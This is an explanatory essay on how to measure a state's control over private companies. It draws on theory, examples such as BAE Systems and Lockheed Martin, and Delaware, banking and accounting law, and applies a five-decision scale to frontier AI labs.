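# How to measure a state's control over a private company, and where frontier AI labs fall

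## What does it mean to control a company?

Controlling a company means having the power to decide what it does on matters that shape its business, or to stop others from deciding. People usually get that power by buying shares, but a company's owner and the party that controls it can be different, and they often are when one of the parties is a state. The British government owns no ordinary shares in BAE Systems, the country's main arms maker. It holds a single special share worth £1, which has no vote and earns no part of the profits. Yet under BAE Systems' *Articles of Association* (2025), the company's rulebook, the government must agree in writing before anyone can lift the 15% ceiling on any one foreign holder's votes or the requirement that the chief executive and most of the board be British.

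The United States government is in nearly the opposite position at the chipmaker Intel. It became the largest shareholder in August 2025 by taking a stake of about 10%, but it promised to vote with the company, with some exceptions, according to Semafor's *Intel sovereign wealth stake is bad news for shareholders*.

How much control each government has depends on which decisions one looks at and which of the state's powers one counts. The British veto covers a short list of rules about who may own and run BAE, and it gives the minister no say over which aircraft the company builds. The American promise binds the government only as a shareholder, and the government can still pass laws and buy chips.

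### Shares, votes, boards and managers

A company is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and take on debt in its own name. Its shares are claims on its profits, and most also carry a vote. Shareholders use their votes to elect directors and change the company's rules. The directors form the board, which has the legal power to run the business. A board that meets a few times a year cannot run a large firm day to day, so it leaves most of the work to managers. At BAE Systems, for example, the board keeps certain matters for itself and leaves daily business to the chief executive and other senior staff (*Matters Reserved for the Board*, 2026).

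A shareholder's voting power need not match the size of its stake. France and Germany have agreed to keep equal voting rights in the tank maker KNDS, however large each country's stake is. Euronews (2026) reported that both plan to cut their stakes to around 30% within two to three years of a stock market listing.

*The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means, is the classic account of how owners lose control. Berle and Means argued that many of the largest American companies had so many shareholders that none could sway the choice of directors, and managers who owned very little of the firm ended up choosing the board. They treated the power to choose the board as the mark of control. The size of a stake is therefore a poor guide by itself. A 10% holder can have the most influence in a company with thousands of small shareholders,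 while someone with 40% can lose every vote to a holder of 51%.

### Who decides what the contract leaves out

Berle and Means described who had control, but economists took much longer to explain what control consists of. The explanation most of them now use began in the summer of 1983, when Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart asked why one firm would ever buy another when it could simply sign a contract with it. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, his published Nobel lecture, Hart (2017) recalls that the two made progress once they stopped assuming that contracts cover everything. Real contracts are vague and leave things out, so what matters is "who has the right to decide about the missing things". Grossman and Hart called this the residual control right and proposed that owning an asset means having that right over it.

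Suppose a workshop has a five-year contract to stamp brackets for a carmaker on a large press. In the third year, the carmaker wants the press to run at night as well, to make battery trays. The contract doesn't cover battery trays because neither firm thought of them when they signed. The night work is worth £100,000 to the carmaker and would cost £20,000 in wages and wear, which leaves a gain of £80,000.

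If the workshop owns the press, it can refuse to run the night shift. The two will probably strike a deal, and if they split the gain evenly, the carmaker pays £60,000 and gains £40,000. If the carmaker owns the press and the workshop only operates it, the carmaker orders the night shift, pays the £20,000 cost and keeps the whole £80,000 gain.

So far the trays get made whoever owns the press, and ownership only changes how the money is divided. But suppose the carmaker must spend £50,000 designing the tray before it can open negotiations. If it expects to get back only £40,000, it won't design the tray, and none will be made. If it owned the press, it would clear £30,000 after paying for the design. Ownership by the carmaker has a drawback too. Suppose the workshop's manager could find a way to save £30,000 on the press, with effort she values at £20,000. She would do it if she owned the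 press, but not if the carmaker owned it and she had to give up half the saving to get its permission.

Grossman and Hart (1986) and Hart and John Moore (1990) modeled this trade-off formally. In Hart's example, a company builds a power plant next to a coal mine and later finds that its contract does not rule out coal with a high ash content.

In these models, residual control rights cover assets such as machines, mines and patents, but not people, who can quit. This limit matters a good deal for firms whose value lies in their staff. If only one person can run the press, the carmaker gains little by buying it, because that person can still demand high pay to run it. Hart makes the same point about an indispensable mine manager.

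Control can also pass from one party to another as circumstances change. Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton showed in 1992 that the best arrangement between an investor and a manager may be one where control depends on how things turn out. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg later found such terms in venture capital contracts, where the investor may gain control of the votes or the board if earnings or net worth fall below a set level. Ordinary debt works similarly, because the manager stays in charge until she misses a payment. Someone who measured control only in a good year would therefore underestimate the investor's control.

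Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised a serious objection to the theory in 1999. They pointed out that clever parties could do without ownership by writing a contract in which the mine manager states her costs, the power plant may challenge the figure, and fines make it unprofitable for either side to lie. Hart accepts the logic, but replies that he knows of nobody who has ever signed such a contract. He concludes that people are not fully rational, which means giving up an assumption of the original models. This seems to damage the proof more than the observation that contracts have gaps and somebody gets to fill them, and measuring control requires only that observation.

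### Owner, regulator, customer, sovereign

In Hart's account, the owner decides whatever a firm's contracts leave open. A state has more ways to make those decisions than a private party does, because it deals with the firm in four roles.

As an owner, a state has whatever rights its shares give it. These may be ordinary votes, seats on the board, or the special powers of a golden share. ECGI's *Golden shares and new state capitalism* recounts how governments often kept golden shares when they sold off state companies in the 1980s and 1990s. In January 1985 the British trade secretary, Norman Tebbit, told Parliament that the government would keep such a share in British Aerospace, BAE Systems' predecessor, after selling its stake, so that nobody could drop the limits on foreign ownership without consent (Hansard 1985). When BAE Systems wanted looser rules in 2002, it needed the minister's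 agreement. The government agreed to give up the 49.5% cap on total foreign holdings and the provision for a Government Director on the board.

As a regulator, the state sets standing rules for a whole class of firms and decides who meets them. Regulation becomes control over a particular decision when a firm needs a permit to act lawfully and officials have wide discretion over granting it. For example, an arms maker that needs a licence for each foreign sale does not fully control whom it sells to. France and Sweden hold no shares in the aircraft makers Dassault Aviation and Saab, which leading families or their foundations control. But Becht, Mejino-Lopez and Wolff (2026), who study how states control defence companies, argue that the two governments keep leverage through export licences, regulatory approvals and orders.

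As a customer, the state can influence a company through the terms of its contracts and the threat of buying elsewhere. Common Wealth's *Welfare to Arms* puts the British defence ministry's share of BAE's worldwide revenue at 21% between 2012/13 and 2021/22, on contracts worth £36 billion. A customer's influence depends on how easily each side could replace the other, and it tends not to extend beyond what the contract covers. Hart gives the example of private prisons, for which American governments write detailed terms on food, hygiene and health care but cannot specify the quality of the guards or their use of force. A contractor can then save money by hiring cheap, unskilled guards. A government that owned the prison could forbid this, and Hart cites some evidence that private prisons are more violent.

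The fourth role is that of sovereign, with powers of compulsion that no private party has. A state can order a named firm to do something, ban its product, seize its property or rewrite its shareholders' rights. Milhaupt, Pargendler and Puchniak (2026), in *Corporate National Identity*, describe how Italy used its "golden power", a legal power to intervene in companies on national security grounds, at the tyre maker Pirelli. The government stripped Pirelli's largest shareholder, the Chinese state company Sinochem, of its governance rights. Effective control passed to an Italian shareholder, though share ownership did not change. Like a lender's rights, these powers go unused most of the time, but even then they can influence a board that expects the state to use them.

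A state can also use its power in one role to gain another, as when a sovereign becomes a shareholder. Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel had to pass a U.S. national security review, so the government could block it. President Trump approved the purchase on condition that the government receive a golden share, which gave it vetoes and appointment rights inside the company.

States often have several roles in a company at once, such as shareholder and customer. In July 2025 the US Defense Department made a deal with MP Materials, the only American company that mines rare earths. The deal included a large equity investment, profit sharing, a guaranteed price and a commitment to buy the output (Kannan, Handler and Lange, 2025, *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership*). The department later invested $1 billion in the missile business of L3Harris, which makes rocket motors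 the military needs. That deal closed on 23 April 2026 and gave the department preferred stock that will convert into ordinary shares when the business lists, plus warrants to buy more (L3Harris, 2026). The department called it the first direct partnership of its kind with a supplier. Defense One's *Pentagon to invest $1B in L3Harris rocket-motor spinoff* (2026) raised the question of conflicts of interest. A buyer that owns part of one bidder has a reason to favour it. Control may also be hard to measure here, because if the business later follows the department's wishes, it could be obeying a shareholder or pleasing a customer.

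So "nationalised or private" is too coarse a scale. The May 2026 version of the defence study, *Who controls the defence industry?*, covers 112 companies in 24 countries and finds that the state tends to own either all of a company or none of it. Formal control varies independently of ownership. BAE and the American firm Lockheed Martin would both count as private, yet BAE scores 33 out of 100 on the study's index of governments' formal rights and Lockheed Martin scores about zero. That score doesn't mean Washington lacks influence, because Becht and colleagues find that it relies instead on security agreements, firms' dependence on its orders, and people who move between government and industry.

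### Frontier AI labs

A frontier AI lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and analyse across most subjects. Examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent Alphabet. People now ask who controls these labs because governments want the models for their own work, including military work, and worry about what others could do with them. Their home governments deal with them mainly as customers, regulators and sovereigns, so a test that looked only at shareholdings would miss most of any control those governments have. The gaps in contracts are also likely to be unusually wide. A lab cannot say exactly what a model will be able to do before training it, so neither a contract nor a licence can list every use in advance. Hart's point about people is also quite relevant here, because a state could take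 over the computers and the trained models and still lose the researchers.

### Why legal tests of control differ

No single legal test settles who controls such a company, because lawmakers wrote the tests for different purposes. A competition authority wants to know whether two firms will keep competing after a deal. A government statistician has to decide whether a company's debts belong in the public accounts, and a court may have to decide whether a state is responsible for what a company did. They can reasonably draw the line in different places. BAE's articles set a low threshold because they are meant to keep foreign influence out. They treat a British company as foreign-controlled once foreigners hold more than 30% of its votes or make up a third of its directors, or once a third of its directors habitually follow foreigners' instructions. That threshold would be too low for deciding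 when a state must pay a company's debts.

Milhaupt and colleagues find the same variety in the law on corporate nationality, which depends on the place of incorporation for some purposes and on the headquarters or who holds the voting shares for others. They think a further test is emerging, based on a government's leverage over the firm rather than on votes alone. TikTok is their clearest case. In 2024 the US Congress declared the video app "controlled by a foreign adversary", namely China. At the time, the parent company's founder, a private citizen, had voting control, and international investors owned 60% of its shares. When the Supreme Court ruled on the law, it paid less attention to ownership and voting control than to whether Chinese authorities could get at the users' data or manipulate what Americans saw.

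## Which decisions would show that a state controls an AI lab?

A state can have final authority over whom a company sells to without having any influence over whom it hires, so it makes more sense to measure the state's power over each kind of decision than over the company as a whole. For a frontier AI lab, the most important decisions are what to build, when to deploy it, whom to sell it to, whom to hire and what to publish.

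### From the steps of a decision to a scale

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, asked why so many organisations survive even though the people who make their decisions do not bear the financial results. Part of their answer is that such organisations split decisions into four steps: proposing a course of action (initiation), choosing which proposals go ahead (ratification), carrying them out (implementation), and measuring and rewarding the performance of the people responsible (monitoring). Managers usually initiate and implement, while a board ratifies and monitors.

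Fama and Jensen considered only private organisations that rely on voluntary contracts, which leaves out the state. But a state with legal powers can take over some of the same steps. An agency that must approve a product before anyone can sell it shares in ratification. A ministry that orders a factory to make shells takes over initiation and leaves the factory nothing to ratify. The scale below builds on that idea, but it is this reference's own and not Fama and Jensen's.

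| Level | What the state can do | Step it takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Nothing | None |
| 1, must be told | Demand information about the decision | The measuring half of monitoring |
| 2, can delay | Hold the decision up for a limited time | Part of ratification |
| 3, can veto | Block the decision for good | Ratification |
| 4, can command | Choose the decision and make the company carry it out | Initiation and ratification |

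Level 1 is weaker than what Fama and Jensen mean by monitoring, because a board can fire the manager if it dislikes what it learns. Even at level 4, the company normally handles implementation. Fama and Jensen argue that complex organisations leave proposals and their execution to whoever has the "specific knowledge", meaning detailed knowledge that is hard to pass on. Few officials know how to train a frontier model, so a government that ordered one would still need the lab's engineers.

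The levels are only a ranking, so the gap between levels 3 and 4 may be much larger than the gap between levels 1 and 2. A veto can also give a state some of the power of a command, because an agency that can refuse approval can say what changes would win it. But the company can still choose to drop the project, which it couldn't do under a command.

### What to build

A lab decides which research to pursue and which training runs to pay for. A training run is the long computation on thousands of chips that produces a model. A state would be at level 1 if labs had to report large runs and at level 3 if each large run needed a permit. It would reach level 4 if it could order a lab to train a model to find flaws in an enemy's computer networks.

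The US Defense Production Act of 1950 shows how a state can command companies in older industries. Under the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, the President may make companies accept contracts that he considers necessary for national defence and put them ahead of all others, which delays other customers if a company cannot serve everyone on time. He may also allocate materials, services and facilities. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 11.6* defines national defence broadly, including energy production, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. According to FEMA's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders*, a company must accept these priority contracts, called "rated orders", with some exceptions, and may not charge more for them than for comparable ordinary orders.

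This power has limits. FEMA tells contractors that they must accept a rated order if they normally sell the item and can meet the delivery terms. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), a supplier may refuse an order for something it makes only for its own use, unless it has sold some in the past two years. A rated order could therefore put the government ahead of other customers for a model that a lab already sells, but it would be a poor way to get a new kind of model built. A lab that kept its best model for its own research might have grounds to refuse to supply it.

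The original Act also let the government requisition property and set ceilings on prices and wages, but Congress let those powers expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Act still has a section on gathering information, which is a level 1 power. The Biden administration relied on the Act to require AI companies to report their safety tests, as Boak (2024) described in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*.

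### When to deploy

This decision covers when a model is released, who gets it first and which safeguards it has. Safeguards are the filters and trained refusals meant to stop users from getting help with a weapon, for example. They belong with the release date because a regulator would usually decide both together, by allowing release once the lab had fixed a given fault.

Drug approval is the closest older example, and its history shows how a delay can turn into a veto. Under the American drug law of 1938, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stepped in. In 1960, the maker of the American version of thalidomide applied. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60-day period each time. The company gave up in 1962, after doctors abroad had linked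 the drug to severe birth defects. Congress then changed the law so that no new drug could be sold until the FDA approved it.

Kelsey's repeated requests suggest that a delay should count as level 2 only if the company can go ahead once a fixed time runs out. If officials can renew the delay without limit, it is a veto. Even a fixed delay can hurt an AI lab more than a drug maker, whose patent runs for years. A six-month hold could use up most of a model's time as a market leader.

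The FDA cannot make a company sell a drug that the company would rather drop. It therefore stays at level 3.

### Whom to sell to

Labs choose their customers and what those customers may do with a model, so a lab can sell to a government but refuse some uses. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (The Cairo Review, 2026) recounts that in early 2026 Anthropic was already selling its Claude models to the US government for classified work, but refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon cited the Defense Production Act in its ultimatum to the company (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*).

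States have had power over arms makers' choice of customers for decades. An American company generally needs a State Department licence to sell a weapon abroad, and the application must name the buyer and the intended use. Officials can refuse the licence, or suspend or revoke it later, on foreign policy grounds, but they cannot make the company take on a foreign customer. The government can, however, use a rated order to compel a sale to itself. Anyone scoring state control over a company's choice of customers therefore has to specify which customers the score covers.

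It is less clear whether a rated order could also remove a lab's limits on use. The rules forbid suppliers from imposing different terms on rated orders than on comparable ordinary ones. A lab that set the same limits for every customer could argue that it normally sells the model with those limits. The government could answer that the product is the model itself and that a supplier's terms cannot block an order for national defence. The wording seems to allow both readings.

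### Whom to hire

A state could influence a lab's staffing by deciding who may see its secrets, which nationalities it may employ or who runs it. In the defence industry, the American government uses security clearances to decide who may see secrets. A contractor may give classified work only to people the government has cleared, and with rare exceptions only citizens qualify. A company also cannot hold a classified contract until the government has cleared its top managers.

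By refusing a security clearance, a state can keep an engineer out of secret work, but the company can still employ that engineer on other work. The effect on the company depends on how much of its work is secret. A lab with one classified team would be little affected. If the state classified the models themselves, most of the research staff would need a clearance, and a lab that relied on foreign researchers could lose many of them. Export law can also restrict who works on a technology, even if nothing is classified. When an American arms maker shows controlled technical data to a foreign employee in the United States, the law treats that as an export, which may need a licence.

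States rarely issue commands about who works at a lab. The Defense Production Act excludes employment contracts from its priority power, so the President can decide which orders a company fills first but cannot use that power to make anyone work there. This fits Hart's point that control over assets does not extend to people.

Power over the top jobs should be scored separately. Fama and Jensen note that boards always have the power to hire and fire the most senior managers. A state that could name a lab's chief executive would also gain influence over the other four decisions, while a state that could only keep foreigners out of one laboratory would not.

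### What to publish

Labs publish research papers and system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities, risks and test results. Some also publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, and a lab cannot take back weights it has published.

The strongest American precedent for state power over publication is "restricted data" under the Atomic Energy Act. The term covers information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel, whoever works it out. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it first. In 1979 the government got a court order that stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case months later, after a newspaper had printed similar material.

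Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret, even if it didn't fund the work. An order lasts a year, but officials can renew it, so it scores 3 under the rule for delays.

States can also compel publication. For example, a drug maker must print its product's known risks on the label. A law that required a lab to publish a system card with set contents would give the state level 4 power over that document, even if the state had no power to block the lab's papers.

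### Are five decisions enough?

The list could also include decisions about custody of the weights, the allocation of computing power, the use of profits and the sale of the company.

There is a good case for also scoring custody, meaning who holds copies of the model. A government with a working copy can run it without asking the lab, and may keep it after a contract ends. For its own use of that model, the government no longer needs power over whom the lab sells to. But the copy gives it no power over what the lab does next. If the state keeps the only copy, for example in a guarded facility, it can block deployment and publication, and the existing scores would reflect that. It is probably best to leave custody out of the five scores and record beside them whether the state has a copy or controls the lab's own.

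A state that rations a lab's chips limits what the lab can build and deploy, because the lab can neither train nor run a model without them. A separate entry for computing power would therefore count the same control twice. A state may also give its orders to a chipmaker or a cloud company and never deal with the lab. Those orders should still count if the lab has no other supplier.

The list can leave out the use of profits. Fama and Jensen treat the claim on a company's profits as separate from the right to make its decisions, and ordinary shareholders have a claim on profits but very little say in decisions. Governments also take a share of profits through tax, which few people would call control. If a state could tell a lab to spend its earnings on one kind of research, that would count as power over what the lab builds.

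The sale of the company is the hardest decision to leave out of the grid. Shareholders who hand nearly everything else to a board generally keep a vote on mergers, new share issues and the board's own membership, according to Fama and Jensen. They have good reason to, because these choices determine who makes all the others. Many governments' special rights also cover decisions of this kind, including Britain's power to keep BAE Systems in British hands. But a veto over a sale may go unused for decades, and we can learn little from it about what the company does in the meantime. Like custody, it belongs beside the grid, so that readers can see it but don't mistake it for power over the company's daily business.

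### Where writers on AI draw the line

Since 2024, some writers on AI policy have used the term "soft nationalization" for a government gradually gaining powers over labs that remain privately owned. These powers range from reporting requirements to permits for training runs to board seats. The writers expected the United States to combine such powers as its security concerns grew, and to buy or seize a lab only as a last resort, because a takeover would be expensive and legally difficult and might slow research.

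The term drew two objections. One was that government contracts and some oversight are normal in many industries, so calling them nationalization of any kind stretches the word. Proponents largely accepted this. The other was that a government frightened enough of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would get past the legal and economic obstacles and take over fully, or do something that looked the same. The reply was that owning a lab is different from controlling it, and that Washington probably wants only certain kinds of control, such as keeping the technology from China. That distinction seems right, since a state at level 4 on all five decisions would gain little from owning the shares except profits. But it would need to be at level 4 on hiring too, and few peacetime laws allow that.

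In an essay in the Cairo Review, Paul Triolo asks who has custody of a model, who may release it, who gets access and who has the final say, rather than whether the state will nationalize the labs. He expects American control to grow in stages. The first, which he thinks has already started, is visibility through reporting and model evaluations. The second is conditional permission, in which the government has a say over some releases and over who may use risky abilities. The third is operational integration, with classified development, government direction of some computing capacity and priority access to chips and power. He thinks seizure becomes a serious option only if all this fails or a crisis hits.

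These stages roughly match level 1, then levels 2 and 3, then level 4 for part of a lab's work. The sequence is plausible as a forecast but works less well as a measure, because a state can be at different stages on different decisions. For example, the American government had a command power over companies' orders decades before it asked any AI lab for a test result.

The essay is more useful on China, where Triolo prefers the term "state steering". He thinks Beijing has little need to seize a lab because it can steer labs through model registration, procurement, the allocation of computing power and Communist Party channels. He also thinks seizing a lab would risk losing its researchers.

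### How to score a power

A bare level can mislead, so each score needs four facts beside it.

The first is scope. A power may cover one product or everything a company makes. If the level of control differs between parts of the business, the record should include both levels, because an average would not accurately describe either part.

The legal basis of a power affects how long it will last and whether a court would uphold it. A state may rely on a statute, a contract, a share or nothing formal. The Defense Production Act, for example, had six days left to run on 5 December 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) had moved its expiry from 30 September to 11 December as part of a stopgap spending law, which the President signed on 2 September, according to the White House. The Act had already lapsed in October and November 2025. During a lapse,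 agencies cannot issue new rated contracts, although they can arguably still place orders under some existing ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. A bill that a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026 would renew the Act until 2031 but limit priority orders to declared emergencies and disasters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

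The next consideration is the penalty for refusing. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties*, someone who wilfully disobeys a priority order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large company, but the prison term may deter its managers. A government can also punish a refusal in ways the statute does not mention, such as by buying from another company.

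The last fact is whether the state has used the power, only threatened to use it, or done neither. An unused power still counts, but a power the state has used for a long time is better evidence of control, because courts and companies have had the chance to test it.

### Lockheed Martin as a worked example

Lockheed Martin, the American maker of the F-35 and F-22 fighters, shows how the grid works on a company with private owners. The scores below rate the US government's control over it.

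| Decision | Level | Scope | Legal basis | Cost of refusing | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to build | 4 | Products it already sells; 0 for designs it funds itself | Defense Production Act | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both | Yes, routinely |
| When to deploy | 3 | Deliveries to the US military | Purchase contracts | The government withholds payment | Yes |
| Whom to sell to | 3 | Foreign buyers; 4 for sales to the US government | Arms export law; Defense Production Act | For illegal exports, up to $1 million and 20 years in prison per violation | Yes |
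| Whom to hire | 3 | Jobs with classified work | Security rules for contractors | Loss of classified contracts | Yes, routinely |
| What to publish | 3 | Classified or export-controlled information | Secrecy law, export law and contracts | Prosecution or loss of contracts | Yes, routinely |

The score for deployment is the most debatable, because any customer can turn down goods that aren't ready. The Pentagon did so from July 2023 to July 2024, when it refused to accept new F-35s with unfinished software and Lockheed had to park them. The power still scores as a veto because Lockheed, unlike an ordinary manufacturer, could not offer the aircraft to another buyer without the US government's permission.

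The veto over foreign buyers has also had large effects. Congress has barred the sale of the F-22 abroad since the late 1990s, so no foreign air force has ever got one, although Japan wanted to buy it.

Lockheed scored about zero in the defence study by Becht and colleagues, but on this grid the US government has at least a veto over some part of each of the five decisions. The government has no comparable power over designs that Lockheed funds itself. The company can design a fighter that nobody ordered, and it needs the government's agreement only to sell it.

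## How do company, banking and investment law decide who controls a company?

Lawmakers and regulators define control because duties follow from it. A shareholder that controls a company may have to prove that its deals with that company are fair. A business that controls an American bank is supervised by the Federal Reserve, and a business that controls another company normally has to include it in its accounts. A foreign buyer that would control an American firm can face a national security review. Each duty has its own test for control, and the tests differ on how large a stake is needed and whether a veto is enough.

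### Company law: Delaware's controlling stockholder

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so its law decides who counts as their controller. The question usually comes up when a company makes a deal with its leading shareholder. Directors who owe their seats to that shareholder may not bargain hard, so when such a deal was challenged in court, Delaware's judges traditionally made the defendants prove that it was entirely fair in both price and process.

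A majority of the votes has always been enough for control, but a court may find control well below a majority. In *Tornetta v. Musk*, a shareholder challenged the stock options that Tesla's board offered its chief executive, Elon Musk, in 2018. The options covered shares equal to about 12% of the company and would vest as Tesla met targets for market value and for revenue or profit. In January 2024 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, found that Musk had controlled Tesla for that one transaction, although he had only 21.9% of the votes.

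The Delaware Supreme Court's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025) recounts why the trial judge found that Musk controlled the decision on his own pay. Most of the reasons had little to do with shares. Musk's posts and his dominance over the other managers gave him great power in the boardroom, and he sped up and slowed down the process as he liked. The judge saw no evidence that the directors had bargained with him over the size of the award, and they had not compared it with what similar companies paid. This reasoning is close to scoring power decision by decision, since the judge could find control over Musk's pay without deciding who controlled the rest of Tesla's business.

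Delaware's legislature narrowed the definition of a controlling stockholder in March 2025 through Senate Bill 21. Under section 144 of the Delaware Code, a stockholder now counts as controlling only with a majority of the votes, the right to choose directors who make up a majority of the board, or at least a third of the votes plus "power to exercise managerial authority over the business and affairs of the corporation". In the last case, the votes and the authority together must give power equivalent to a majority holder's. A holder with 21.9% would now fall short however much the board deferred to him. The law also lets a controller protect most deals from challenge by getting approval from either a committee of disinterested directors or a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders.

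Delaware's Supreme Court has since ruled on both matters without settling what control means. In December 2025 it restored Musk's award, ruling that cancelling it was the wrong remedy. The court said its justices had "varying views on the liability determination" (quoted in O'Connell (2025), *Current Month (December 2025)*). According to Mondaq's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point*, the court could have reversed the decision by rejecting the lower court's broad definition of a controller, but it chose a narrower ground. The finding that Musk had control therefore stands, but the Supreme Court has not endorsed it.

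In February 2026, the same court upheld Senate Bill 21 in *Rutledge v. Clearway*. Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* (2026) lists the two questions the court answered, neither of which concerned the one-third line: whether the new protections unlawfully took power from the Court of Chancery, and whether the legislature could extinguish claims that had already arisen.

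Lawyers still disagree about whether the older test survives. Some law professors argue that the statute settles only who can use its new protections and leaves the judges' own definition unchanged. *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) calls that claim "jaw-dropping". The professors' reading is hard to accept because the statute provides that nobody outside its definition shall be deemed a controlling stockholder, though it does have some support in the text, which applies the definitions only "for purposes of this section".

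CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) describes two schools in an old argument about control. The functional school accepts that a small stake can support control in combination with other things, while the formal school looks at power over the board and treats a third of the votes as a practical minimum. Delaware's legislature sided with the formal school, which makes the law more predictable but leaves a gap. *Contract Rights and Control* (2025) points out that another section of Delaware's code lets a company sign a contract giving a shareholder wide authority over its management. A government with a small stake and such a contract could direct much of the business without counting as a controlling stockholder, as long as it didn't choose most of the board.

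### Banking law: a scale for "controlling influence"

Under the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, one company controls another if it has 25% or more of any class of voting shares, controls the election of most of the directors, or exercises a "controlling influence" over management or policies. Congress added the last condition in 1970, according to the Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020), because an investor could stay below the fixed thresholds and still direct a bank. The Act is meant to ensure that whoever controls a bank is fit to do so and to keep banks separate from commercial businesses. The Federal Reserve therefore reads "controlling influence" broadly, and an investor can have it without always getting its way.

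For decades, investors often had to rely on unpublished Federal Reserve precedents to judge whether it would consider them in control of a company. The 2020 rule replaced much of that guidance with a public scale. Morrison Foerster's *Federal Reserve Issues Final Rule on Control Regulations* (2020) reprints the official chart, and the table below gives its main limits. The Federal Reserve presumes that an investor has control if it breaks any limit in its row.

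| Investor's share of votes | Seats on the board | Business between the two | Senior managers from the investor | Contract rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Under half | No limit | No limit | No agreement to manage the company |
| 5% to under 10% | Under a quarter | Under 10% of the company's revenue or expenses | One at most, never the chief executive | None that significantly restrict the company's decisions |
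| 10% to under 15% | Under a quarter | Under 5%, on market terms | One at most, never the chief executive | Same |
| 15% to under 25% | Under a quarter, and not the chair | Under 2%, on market terms | None | Same |
| 25% and over | Control, whatever the other facts | | | |

Suppose an investment company has 12% of the votes in a bank with twelve directors and $400 million in annual revenue. The company has named two of the directors, and one of its employees is the bank's head of lending. It also pays the bank $12 million a year for services at market prices, which is 3% of the bank's revenue. All of this is within the limits, but naming a third director would break one, because the company would then have named a quarter of the board.

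So would a contract that let the investor veto new lines of business. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 225.31 Control proceedings* (2023) lists such a veto among the rights that restrict a company's discretion, along with influence over senior managers' pay, dividends, mergers and spending. A right to receive financial reports or to be consulted regularly does not count as a restriction.

Now suppose the investor has no veto but raises its stake from 12% to 16%, while its directors, its employee at the bank and its service contract stay the same. The Federal Reserve would then presume control, because an investor at this level may not supply any senior manager and because the $12 million contract is worth more than 2% of the bank's revenue.

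Even if the investor respects every limit, the Federal Reserve can still find on the facts that it has control at 12%. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 225.32 Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (2021) and the section after it, an investor is presumed to lack control only if it has less than 10% of each class of votes. Above that, the Federal Reserve generally does not expect to find control unless one of its presumptions of control applies. An investor can contest a finding of control at a hearing.

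The Federal Reserve's scale is a good model for measuring control by degree because it considers votes, board seats, staff, contracts and trade together. It also gives the same contract more weight when the investor has more votes, which seems right, since a supplier that can help to replace the directors is harder to refuse. For example, TikTok's American business passed in January 2026 to a joint venture controlled by American investors, but Milhaupt and colleagues note that its Chinese former parent, ByteDance, kept 19.9% of the equity and still licenses the recommendation algorithm to it. That stake is too small for Delaware's one-third rule, but if ByteDance's shares carry votes, a licence fee equal to 2% of the venture's expenses would be enough to presume control on the Federal Reserve's scale.

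The Federal Reserve first proposed to count business that was important to either the investor or the company. It later counted only business that was important to the company, reasoning that a contract on which the investor depends gives the investor a motive to interfere, but not necessarily the ability. Anyone measuring a government's influence as a customer should likewise distinguish motive from ability.

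The thresholds are less persuasive. Several commenters told the Federal Reserve that they were too low, and some objected that influence over one contract is different from influence over a whole company. The Fed kept them mainly because they matched its past practice, so they are based on regulators' experience, not on estimates of how much influence a given stake provides. Although the evidence comes in tiers, the Fed still decides only whether an investor has control.

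### Accounting: power, returns and the link between them

Accountants use control to decide which companies' assets and debts belong in a group's accounts. Under IFRS 10, the international standard in force since 2013, an investor controls a company only if it meets three conditions. It must have power, meaning existing rights that let it direct the activities that significantly affect the company's returns. It must be exposed to variable returns, such as dividends that rise and fall with the company's results. And it must be able to use its power to affect those returns. The third condition excludes agents, such as a fund manager who picks every investment for a normal fee and so has power over the fund, but uses it on behalf of other people.

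An investor can have power without a majority. In one of the standard's examples, an investor with 48% has power because thousands of shareholders own the rest, none of them has more than 1%, and they have no arrangement to vote together.

Only substantive rights count towards power, meaning rights that the holder has the practical ability to use when decisions need to be made. For example, an investor has a contract to buy a majority of a company's shares in 25 days, and the shareholders cannot hold a meeting for at least 30 days. The investor already has power, because nobody can vote to change the company's direction before the investor owns the shares. If the purchase were six months away, the current shareholders would still have power.

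Protective rights guard their holder's interests without giving it power over the company. They concern fundamental changes to the business or apply only in exceptional circumstances. Examples are a lender's right to seize assets after a default and a minority shareholder's right to approve the issue of new shares. The British government's veto over BAE Systems' ownership rules looks protective. The government would also fail the test on returns, because its special share earns no part of the profits.

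A veto over ordinary business, such as the yearly budget, can be substantive. If it is, it may prevent a majority owner from having control, because the owner cannot direct the company alone. The veto doesn't give its holder control, because the holder cannot direct the company alone either.

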